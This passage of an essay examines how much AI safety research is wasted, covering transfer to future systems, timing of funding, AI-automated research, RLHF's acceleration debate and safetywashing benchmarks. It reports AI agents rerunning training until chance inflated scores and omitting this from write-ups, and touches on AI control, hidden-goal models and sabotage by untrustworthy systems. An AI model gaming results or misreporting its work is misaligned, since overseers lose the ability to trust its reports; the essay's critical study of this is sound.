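The substitutes also become less useful over time. The 2024 survey predicted that developers would eventually train models on any safety test with public questions, after which a good score would mean little. Models also change, so researchers may need to repeat a study of one kind of training when companies adopt another.

Safety researchers also get less outside review. Two of McLean's interviewees wanted more contact with universities, because researchers share much of their work only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Posting there is faster than publishing in a journal, but fewer experts check the work and its average quality is lower. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, was more worried about research that groups keep secret. She thought secrecy was a bad sign, since the work gets little criticism and people with impressive results are tempted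 to share them. The 2025 survey looked for critiques of each direction and found technical ones "somewhat rare", though it says it probably missed many.

Peer review is not a very strong safeguard, however. Among the faulty clinical trials behind the 85 percent estimate, most of those published in journals had passed peer review. Forum readers also catch some mistakes quickly, including AE Studio's invented titles and the missing entry for Byrnes. But they comment on whatever interests them, so a dull paper with a serious error may get no review.

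John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the waste starts earlier, when researchers choose their problems. In a December 2024 LessWrong post, he compared the field to the man in the joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. He argued that researchers work on problems they can make progress on and neglect the harder ones that will determine whether advanced AI is safe.

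Selection could produce this pattern without anyone intending it. Imagine 100 researchers, half of them working on tractable problems and half on hard ones. Each year, 90 percent of those on tractable problems have enough results to get their funding renewed, compared with 50 percent of the others. After three years, about 36 people remain on the tractable problems and 6 on the hard ones. About 85 percent of the remaining researchers now work on tractable problems, and newcomers will mostly learn from those researchers.

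The 2025 survey fits Wentworth's description. Only 65 of the 772 papers and posts under its 74 entries (8 percent) are in the theory section, while interpretability and tests of models make up half. But theorists tend to publish less often, and the survey says it mostly captures work on problems that people can already write papers about. It would therefore include a small share of theory even if Wentworth were wrong.

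Wentworth's argument also assumes that progress on tractable problems won't help with the hard ones, which most of his opponents dispute. Garriga-Alonso listed Wentworth's own research among the theoretical work he thought unlikely to help. So critics inside the field agree that a lot of its work is wasted but disagree about which part. If all their criticisms were right, nearly all of the field's work would be wasted, including their own.

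### Reasons to expect less

Failed projects in AI safety often take little time or money. A researcher can test many ideas about a small language model in days, whereas a clinical trial can take years. Four of the projects that left the list after 2023 had a combined budget of about $449,000. Hubinger pointed out that experiments have also become easier as models have improved.

AI safety researchers can also move quickly to a promising subject. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. The 2025 survey lists this as a new direction that already has 17 papers and posts. A biologist who needed new equipment and ethical approval would have taken much longer to start on a new subject.

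AI companies can use a result almost immediately. DeepMind's researchers work for the company that runs Gemini, so they could put their misuse monitors into the product themselves. Medical researchers usually wait far longer to see their findings used.

Each advantage has a drawback. Quick experiments make it easy to publish a result before checking it against a simple alternative, as happened with sparse autoencoders. Researchers who change subjects quickly can leave a difficult one half-finished. Companies have the most reason to adopt methods that help their products, but those methods may do little about the dangers that worry safety researchers most. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the field was too close to the leading companies.

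A typical failed project in AI safety probably costs less than one in medicine, but researchers are less likely to notice that it has failed. Whether the total loss is higher depends on how long they keep working on it after it has failed, and none of these sources measures that.

### Which comparisons are fair?

It is tempting to put these figures beside those from established fields, but the closest matches are misleading.

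| Figure for AI safety | Tempting comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of directions left the active list within a year | 30 percent of clinical trials stopped early | A trial has a planned end and an official record, while a direction has neither |
| 35 percent of graded grants fell short of expectations | 93 percent of drug programmes fail | Matching a funder's expectations is much easier than winning a regulator's approval |
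| 9 of 17 experts thought the field too theoretical | About 85 percent of health studies have an avoidable fault | Opinions about a whole field are not counts of faulty studies |

The first two rows don't show that AI safety is less wasteful than medicine, though a defender of the field could easily quote them as if they did. The drug figure is high because regulators demand proof that a drug works. If somebody required the same proof that a safety method would control a very capable AI system, nearly every project so far would fail.

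Comparing AI safety with the rest of machine learning would be much fairer. Researchers in both fields use similar models, write similar code and often publish at the same conferences. One could take safety papers and other papers from the same conference and year, then count how many were still uncited after five years, how many included code, and how many had results that another team could reproduce. Gundersen's attempt to reproduce 22 AI studies shows that testing reproducibility is practical. This comparison would still miss forum posts, secret work and projects that ended without a paper.

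Small, speculative grants in other fields would be a fair comparison for the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, but only if the same people graded both sets by the same rules. Another reviewer might count a grant as a failure even though Sempere rated it "as successful as expected".

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would start following projects when they receive funding, before anyone knows the results. Funders and companies would list all the safety projects they approved in a given year. The researchers would draw a random sample and match each project with an ordinary machine-learning project of similar cost, length and staff experience. At the start, each team would write down its goal and estimate its odds of success.

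After two years, and again after five, two graders would separately answer the same questions about every project:

- Has anyone used the result, including people who never cited it?
- Does the main finding hold up when somebody else repeats the work?
- Did the project lose value through a fault that the team could have prevented?
- If the project failed, did the team publish the failure?
- How long did work continue after the results turned against it?

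The graders would have to interview the teams and likely users, because Sempere's follow-ups revealed work that his searches had missed. The interviews would also need to include engineers at AI companies, who may use a method without mentioning it in public.

The sample would have to be much larger than 23. If 30 percent of ordinary projects and 40 percent of safety projects went unused, the study would need about 350 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At ten hours per project, grading all 700 once would take 7,000 hours, or about four years of one person's time, which is a small expense for a field with this much funding.

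Privacy might be a bigger obstacle than cost. Sempere kept most of his individual grades private because a public failure could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his judgements might be wrong. A larger study could publish only the totals, the questions and the grading rules.

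## Will work on today's AI systems apply to later ones?

Safety researchers worry most about AI systems far more capable than today's, which nobody has built yet. If companies build them in a new way, a lot of present work could become obsolete at the same time. This is the strongest reason to expect unusual waste in AI safety. Medical researchers face less of this risk, since human bodies will work in much the same way in twenty years. A five-year study of safety projects could establish whether anyone used their results, but not whether the results will help with the more capable systems.

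Findings about one kind of AI system transfer if they are useful for a later, different kind. When language models displaced earlier kinds of AI system, some safety methods transferred very well and others didn't. Whether to do more work now or wait depends mostly on how soon the danger arrives and how much of the work AI systems will soon be able to do.

### Airbags and horses

Michael Littman compared work on long-term AI safety to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. To design an airbag, an engineer has to know how fast cars crash and where the driver sits. Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) summarises Littman's reasons. He thought AGI was many breakthroughs away, and didn't believe anyone could reach it with deep neural networks and reinforcement learning alone. Littman himself worked on how to specify what people want from an AI system. He thought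 this was a great problem for present technology but no help with long-term safety, because nobody knew what AGI would look like.

Part of this now looks mistaken. The most capable systems of 2026 are deep neural networks trained partly by reinforcement learning, and the philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that it is already debatable whether they count as AGI. Research on specifying what people want also mattered more than Littman expected, since it produced reinforcement learning from human feedback. Littman's other complaint, that safety researchers were making deductions nobody could test, has held up better, and several people in the field now say much the same about its early theory.

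In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier made a more careful argument, using the history of city transport. New York in the 1890s had over a hundred thousand horses. Their manure covered the streets and drew flies that spread typhoid, and their carcasses often lay where they fell. Sweepers cleared paths for pedestrians, carts took the manure to special blocks, and factories turned dead horses into glue. A planner who expected ever more horses would have paid for better ways to remove the waste, but cars then replaced the horses.

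Gauthier concluded that the problems safety researchers now study may vanish, as the horse manure problem did. Even if a problem persists, today's solution may not work for later systems. For example, runaway horses and speeding cars both kill pedestrians, but traffic lights, which help control cars, would not stop a runaway horse.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the sweepers. They made the streets healthier while there were horses, and nobody would call their work wasted because cars came later. Some safety measures also carried over to cars, since carriages already had brakes and their drivers already kept to one side of the road. But Gauthier was asking about research that people justify by how much it will help with later, more dangerous systems, and its usefulness today doesn't answer his question.

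### What has changed since 2018

Gauthier listed nine features of machine learning that might change, and guessed that most would be obsolete within decades. He admitted that this was only an intuition. Eight years later, a rough check gives this result:

| Feature that might change | Position in late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Still standard, though agents can keep notes as they work | Little |
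| Reinforcement learning in separate time steps | Still in heavy use, but models first learn from huge amounts of text | Partial |
| Training data come independently from an unchanging source | Still the usual starting assumption | Little |
| Agents choose from a fixed set of actions | Models choose from a fixed list of word fragments, but can combine them into almost any command | Partial |
| The designer specifies what each action does | Agents write and run their own programs on real computers | Large |
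| Learning by gradient descent | Still standard | Little |
| Models with a set number of parameters | Still standard, with search tools and outside notes added | Little |
| Separate tasks or objectives | One model handles almost any written request, though developers still train it to raise defined scores | Large |
| Probability as the framework for learning | Models still learn by predicting how likely each next word fragment is | Little |

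Five of the nine features have hardly changed, which is reassuring for anyone who works on today's systems. But eight years is too short to refute a prediction about decades, and a single change could matter a great deal. For example, developers test a model before release and assume it will stay much the same afterwards. A model that kept learning after release would undermine those tests. AI systems don't seem to have reached that point yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a new test based on a complex board game, and the results suggest that they still struggle to learn from experience.

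A safety problem can also survive a change that looked likely to remove it. Gauthier thought the problem of specifying rewards would stay relevant only if several of these features lasted, including the designer's control over what each action does. Designers have largely lost that control, but models still get high scores in ways their developers didn't want.

Solutions have a mixed record of carrying over to later systems. Researchers applied training from human feedback to simulated robots and later to chatbots, and linear probes to image classifiers and later to language models. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built tiny grid worlds to test agents for unsafe behaviour, such as acting differently when a supervisor is absent. The grids are of little use for testing a chatbot, but researchers still study the same question when they ask whether a language model behaves differently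 because it thinks it is being tested.

Findings can also stop holding even when the approach to AI stays the same. Most of the trends from the Inverse Scaling Prize reversed or disappeared in a larger language model of the same general kind. These cases are all well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often work transfers to later systems. They suggest that a general method or a well-chosen question stays useful longer than a particular measurement.

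### Direct and indirect transfer

A January 2026 post on the Alignment Forum discusses whether research on language models would still reduce the danger if the first AI able to take over were not a language model. In the post, "language model" covers any system that developers train on large amounts of data about the world and then adjust with further training, using gradient descent in both stages. The alternatives include systems that learn mainly by updating a memory bank, hybrids that rely on symbolic rules, and systems whose design other AIs have guided piece by piece.

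Direct transfer means applying the research itself to a new system. The author expects this to work best for tests of behaviour, because these tests need only a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers could ask the new system the same questions and search its answers with the same automated tools.

Researchers should also be able to repeat experiments on deliberately flawed models, such as those in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to find it. The result might not hold for a new kind of system, but researchers could reuse the design, and AI coding assistants could do most of the work of rerunning the experiment.

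The author expects a fair amount of interpretability research to transfer too. A system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it at any moment, so people should be able to explain what it is doing in terms of the few active parts. Different systems may also learn similar internal representations because they learn about the same world. If so, researchers might be able to translate an unfamiliar system's activations into a language model's concepts, or even into English.

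Research on reading a model's written reasoning would apply least to a new system, since that system might not write any. Some training methods might also fail on a system that used memory in an unusual way.

These forecasts are plausible, but a test that runs on a new system may not produce a meaningful result. The author gives the example of a questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models but predicts nothing about another kind of system. A disappointing interpretability method, such as sparse autoencoders, could transfer perfectly to new systems and be no more useful there. Written reasoning is already becoming a less complete guide to language models.

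The author also assumes that the new systems will be at most moderately superhuman and that developers will be able to train them to do specific things. Both assumptions make it easier for today's work to transfer. The author was planning to work on language models and wrote the post partly to check that this was sensible, which gives readers a reason to be a little wary of the answer. A commenter added that much of the work assumes even less about the system than the post suggests. Research on AI control, which tries to limit the damage an untrustworthy system can do, often assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer.

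Research that makes language models more trustworthy could indirectly help with later AI systems, even ones that have nothing in common with language models. Companies will probably use language models to help design, train and monitor those systems. A model with hidden goals could sabotage that work or pass its goals on to its successor, whereas a trustworthy one could watch the new system for signs of trouble. But the models would also have to put full effort into work that people can't easily check, and report when they had failed.

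### Small experiments in the future

*AIs at the current capability level may be important* gives another reason why today's work might remain useful. Once AI systems can do most of the labour of safety research, computing power may become the main constraint. Researchers would then save computing power by running experiments on models much weaker than the best available, and some of those models might be about as capable as today's.

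In the post's example, an experiment requires a million runs of a leading model, and an AI researcher uses only 1,000 more to set it up. It would be worth spending ten times as much on the set-up to get an equally useful experiment on a model that costs a hundredth as much to run. The total cost would fall from 1,001,000 runs of the leading model to the equivalent of 20,000, a saving of 98 percent.

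If research develops this way, the test beds built for today's models will need adapting but will still help with later ones. Methods with a sound reason to work at any scale will be especially valuable. The weak point is extrapolating from small models to large ones, which is where the Inverse Scaling Prize went wrong. A cheap experiment is less useful if its result holds only for small models.

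### Wentworth's doubt

John Wentworth, who accuses the field of working on easier problems instead of the ones that matter most, doubts that any of this work will apply to superintelligence. He considers it obvious that the approach to building AI will change before then, and he expects progress on the smaller problems of one approach to help little with the next. He has trouble thinking of a current alignment technique that could plausibly work on a system far beyond human ability, which might not use neural networks or think in human language at all.

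A commenter who debated this with him replied that people may not have to get that far. They may only need AI systems that are good and trustworthy enough to take over the research, and present methods could produce those. People could also choose to keep using present methods even if better ones existed. The commenter thought that using present methods carefully might bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25 percent.

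That is still an enormous risk, and a company that kept to an old method would need some assurance that its rivals were doing the same. Wentworth mainly answers, however, that the handover is the hard part, and that anyone who could manage it would already have solved most of the problem. They would have to distinguish good research from research that only looks good, and make sure that the AI's successors, and their successors, stayed aligned.

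Wentworth's argument is strong against anyone who expects today's techniques to control a superintelligence directly, but weaker against work on the first AI systems that do research, because companies are already building those from language models.

### When to do the work

Even research that will transfer may be worth more if it is done later, when people know more about the AI they need to make safe. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that such specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

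Some other work is worth more if people do it early:

- *Course setting*: if a field is going in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort than a late one.
- *Self-improvement*: people have longer to use a skill that they learn early.
- *Growth*: an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- *Serial depth*: some research has to go through many stages in order, and adding more people won't make up for a late start.

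Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that starting only a couple of years ahead might be enough. He advised people to give more weight to course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade and leave more specific research until afterwards. He made exceptions for early research that attracted mainstream scientists or showed whether a risk was credible.

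By that schedule, it is now time for specific research. Ord's advice also depended on surveys in which AI experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. His own median for AI that transforms the world is now 2038, with an 80 percent range of three to 100 years. He recommends preparing for an early arrival while keeping some long-term projects going. He points out that the core technology could change again by 2035, as it has over the past nine years. He says people who take this seriously should be less keen on approaches tailored to today's world.

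The economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people will know more later, and will have more resources if they save now. He compared building a field of AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field for preventing nuclear war. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he added that engineers have usually learned to control a technology by studying in detail how it performs real tasks.

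Hanson makes one exception, for the case where a single system could suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. People would then have to act beforehand, and since they couldn't predict the date, they would have to start early. He thinks this case is unlikely because innovation mostly comes in small steps. In 2019 he expected human-level AI to take at least a century.

Hanson's reasons for waiting were better than his forecast, and they now favor doing a good deal of research. He said people should usually wait until a technology appears "in a substantial form" before they try to foresee its problems. AI agents now do real jobs and have caused security incidents, so researchers can study the kind of detail that Hanson wanted them to wait for. His argument still counts against detailed plans for systems that nobody can describe.

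He also assumes that people can save resources for later, which is true of money but not of researchers' time. Waiting is much less appealing if a field is short of experienced people rather than funds.

### A dollar now or a dollar later

The expected-value method for comparing grants also works for deciding when to spend. A funder can spend a dollar on safety research now, or invest it at 5 percent a year and spend $1.28 in five years. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives before then. If it does, it will probably resemble present systems, so research done now has an 80 percent chance of applying to it, and the saved money comes too late. If it arrives later, research done now has only a 20 percent chance of applying, but the saved money can fund better-aimed research that has an 80 percent chance of applying.

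Spend now: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

Spend later: 0.6 × 0.8 × 1.28 ≈ 0.61

The dollar buys 44 cents' worth of useful research now or 61 cents' worth later, so waiting is better. The two options would be equal if the chance of an early arrival were about 51 percent. Well-informed people disagree about whether the chance is higher or lower than that. Ord quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, which would put the chance of an early arrival at roughly half or a little more. Ord's own median implies a lower chance.

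Today's work is most likely to apply to later AI systems if the danger comes soon, which is also when money saved for later is worthless. Anyone who thinks AI will change completely before it becomes dangerous should usually also expect more time. It would therefore be a mistake to discount today's work by the same amount regardless of when the danger comes.

Small side benefits can reverse the result. If spending the dollar now also trains people who will do an extra 30 cents' worth of useful research in the slower case, its value rises to 62 cents. The first few projects of either kind are likely to be worth more than the hundredth, so a funder would normally fund some of both.

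### Will AI researchers make the work redundant?

AI systems may soon do safety research far more cheaply than people can. If they cut its cost to a tenth, the saved dollar in the example would buy more than $6 worth of useful research. Spending the money now would then make sense only if the funder were about 93 percent sure that the danger would come first. A study that took a human team a year could still be correct and useful, but most of the money spent on it would have been wasted.

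AI systems already do much of the routine work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

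The whole research process is also speeding up. The evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic and found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

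AI systems have done much worse when they had to come up with a new method. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

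Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, though both noted in their records that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Human researchers made the same error when they mistook random variation for progress in mathematical reasoning, but an AI system can make it much faster. Newer models that seemed to remember the human method did better but still didn't match it.

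MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test with a similar outcome. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering themselves but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other weaknesses, the agents were bad at abandoning an approach that wasn't working.

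These results are compatible with METR's, because agents can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the main ideas. That division of work is itself shifting. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. The tests by Epoch AI and others covered only three research problems, and models are improving quickly.

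For now, routine safety projects, such as running a known test on many models, are the most at risk of becoming redundant. Some could reasonably wait until agents can do them for almost nothing. Choosing what to test and recognising a bad result will probably take longer to automate.

### Work that has to come first

Waiting for cheap AI labour could leave very little time to use it. An AI system that can do safety research for a tenth of the price can probably do other AI research just as cheaply, so dangerous systems might follow within months. If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, safety research doesn't catch up, and any step that depends on human judgement or a slow experiment has less time to finish.

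People also need a way to check AI systems that do research before relying on them. Suppose only one in ten of these systems' safety results is sound, and a check passes 90 percent of the sound results and 30 percent of the unsound ones. Three-quarters of the results that pass will be unsound. If the check passed only 3 percent of the unsound results instead, that share would fall below a quarter.

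People can't safely leave AI systems to invent that better check on themselves. Epoch AI's researchers had to examine every result themselves because the models' reports were misleading, and they could do so only because there were few results to read. Research on detecting sabotage, exaggeration and hidden goals in present models is therefore useful even if AI systems later do nearly everything else. It has to be ready before people hand over the research, and the first systems to take over will probably be similar to today's models.

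## Can failed safety research do harm beyond its cost?

Besides wasting money and labour, safety research can speed up AI development, give people false confidence in a dangerous system, or draw researchers and funders away from better work. The argument from normal waste leaves out these other harms. There is some evidence for all three, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the damage, and the best-known accusation of harm is against a method that succeeded.

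### Safer products sell better

Safety research can make AI systems easier to sell, because few customers want a system that ignores its instructions. A forum post on when AI safety research does harm gives the example of a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, which no company could sell at a profit. Safety research that makes the robot do what its owner wants also makes it profitable, and the profits can pay for more powerful robots.

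The main worry in the post is that safety research will lead people to release a system they would otherwise have held back. The people deciding don't want to die in a catastrophe, so they won't accept unlimited risk. But they have little reason to count the loss to future generations, so they accept more risk than they should. Suppose a company will release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent. Without safety research the chance is 10 percent, so the company waits. If research cuts the chance to 4 percent, the company releases the system, and the risk to the world rises from zero to 4 percent even though the system is safer.

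This holds only if the company and its rivals would have waited. If one of them would have released the system at 10 percent risk, the same research cuts the risk by more than half.

The effect also depends on whether failures appear gradually or suddenly. If danger grows gradually, each improvement in safety reduces the harm. If systems look safe until they suddenly fail, a little research may remove only the early failures that would have kept companies cautious. The post's author thinks theoretical work adds more to total safety research because companies have less reason to do it themselves.

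### The dispute over human feedback

Much of the argument has been about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended his work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had wanted to study harder methods of supervision and thought researchers had to get the simple one working first. He also thought that training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well commercially, and that others would soon have used human feedback anyway. He expected that without his work, the team that built ChatGPT would have done "this or something else equally good".

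Christiano's "wild guess" was that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that ChatGPT mainly showed the public what language models could already do, which people would have learned by the time GPT-4 came out. He added that crediting every important event in AI with this much investment would give a total far larger than the actual investment.

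Neither figure rests on data. Habryka's is too high if much of the money would have arrived a few months later, and Christiano was judging his own work. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026). OpenAI found that people preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a large one, and Ngo thinks the large one had been trained by imitation. That would make human feedback much more valuable than Christiano thought. But Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thinks the small model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it.

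### The charge against the whole field

Ngo's complaint extends beyond one method to the whole field, which he says planned to advance safety faster than capabilities and mostly did the opposite. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei argued for larger language models partly because safety researchers needed them. Some researchers joined WebGPT, a project to let models look things up online, because they hoped it would make models more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped start its first large language model. Anthropic built a general-purpose assistant to study alignment, and that assistant led to Claude.

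Some of them justified the work by warning of an "overhang", in which holding back research now lets unused computing power and easy discoveries build up, so that AI later improves dangerously fast. This could be true of any one input. But Ngo points out that people have used the argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, which leaves very little to slow progress later. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, who defended most of Christiano's reasoning in a long reply to Ngo, agreed that the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

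Several commenters asked what would have happened without the field. One said it was easy to point to safety research that sped up AI, but hard to know the ratio of safety to capabilities progress if nobody had openly worked on alignment. Another thought that capabilities were much easier to advance than safety, and that any warning about powerful AI would inevitably inspire some people to build it. If so, the field may have had no better option.

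Ngo replies that nobody can reliably estimate these alternatives. He is probably right, but this also means he can't show that the field made things worse. He admits this, and says he isn't confident that faster AI has been bad for the world. He argues more firmly that nobody should trust a community with great power if it tends to achieve the opposite of its stated goals.

The Anthropic researcher also thought Ngo had left out the benefits. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will help companies sell AI. Things could also be worse. Models might have reasoned without writing anything people could read, or been nearly useless for work that is hard to check. Ngo attributed most of this to luck. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a more hopeful post, guesses that the field has done 10 to 20 percent of the work, though its author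 doesn't expect the rest to be finished in time.

If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally able, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed that work up by only about 10 percent. But a few projects can do most of the harm, just as a few can do most of the good. A single method that every company adopts can speed up capabilities work far more than its inventors' share of the workforce would suggest.

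The same dispute applies to current work. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo's list of mistakes he thinks the field is repeating. The list includes building automated alignment researchers, since these could also speed up capabilities research.

### Safety tests that track capability

Weak research can also do harm by persuading people that a system is safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether popular safety tests measure anything different from general ability. It uses "safetywashing" to mean passing off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

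The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They used each model's value on this combination as its capabilities score. For each safety test, they then ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety result, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings as a percentage. A negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

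| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
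| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to tricks that get around a model's rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Willingness to disagree with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model.

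The way researchers score a test can make the difference. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

(calibration error) + (average of p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is always 90 percent sure and one that is always 60 percent sure can both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores would then be 0.09 and 0.24. The first model looks better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

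One reader objected that newer models are usually more capable and have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if a test measured safety well. This may explain some of the results. But TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7 percent correlation with capability among base models, which developers haven't trained to act as assistants.

A safety improvement can be real even when it correlates highly with capability. If larger models do repeat fewer misconceptions, that is good, but safety researchers needn't spend their time on it. Ren and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend working on problems that greater capability won't fix.

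### What later studies found

According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), major AI companies often present scores on fixed safety tests as signs of progress when they release a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains why a more capable model can be more dangerous. GPT-2 knew too little to help anyone design a weapon, whereas GPT-5 might be able to help.

A later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), also compared 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently, while capability tests with the same label ranked them similarly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between tests were close to zero or negative. A company could therefore choose a test on which its model looks safe, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

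Tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a comparison of four agent-safety tests on 12 models that found little agreement between them. It also reports almost no relation, across its full set of models, between refusing harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, is more encouraging. It reports that safety and capability were only partly correlated, and that safety training made agents less vulnerable by much more than greater capability alone would predict.

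This is good evidence that safety scores can mislead, but there is much weaker evidence that misleading scores have caused harm. For that to happen, somebody has to believe the score and take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Ren and colleagues describe Google DeepMind reporting a test as a safety measure although its designers had included it only for comparison, but they don't trace any dangerous decision to it.

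Christiano considered a similar worry, that training models on human feedback hides their faults and leaves people feeling safe. He replied that developers would have hidden the same faults with cruder methods, and that researchers can still study models that haven't been trained this way.

### The doomed climber

Even a safety measure that works might make matters worse. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, compares AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her fall from four feet, where she would break only a few bones.

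Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI is likely to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The three philosophers define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject.

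An optimist would reject the first, arguing that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes great precision, which destruction doesn't require. Even if safety usually stays ahead, one lapse could lead to destruction.

The argument needs failure to be very likely, though not certain. Suppose a safety measure has a probability p of preventing failure altogether but triples the damage if failure still happens. The expected damage is then 3 × (1 − p) times what it would have been without the measure, so the measure helps if p is above two-thirds. If it raises the damage by only 10 percent, it helps if p is just over 9 percent or higher. Nobody knows p or the increase in damage for AI, and the first premise amounts to assuming that p is zero.

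Looking only at the first failure can also give the wrong answer. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. They accept that such cases complicate their argument. They also do not object to ordinary measures to limit damage, such as an antiviral drug against a known virus, unless those measures encourage faster AI development.

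So the argument is against safety measures that prevent small accidents, do little about large ones, and encourage people to build something more powerful. It is not a general reason to stop safety research.

### Crowding out better work

The cost of a failed project, properly counted, already includes its own researchers' time. The project does further harm if it draws in other researchers. If a $1 million project seems to succeed and ten other teams then spend $1 million each following it up, the false lead has cost $11 million. Psychiatrists spent decades on a few supposed genes for depression and lost far more than the first studies had cost.

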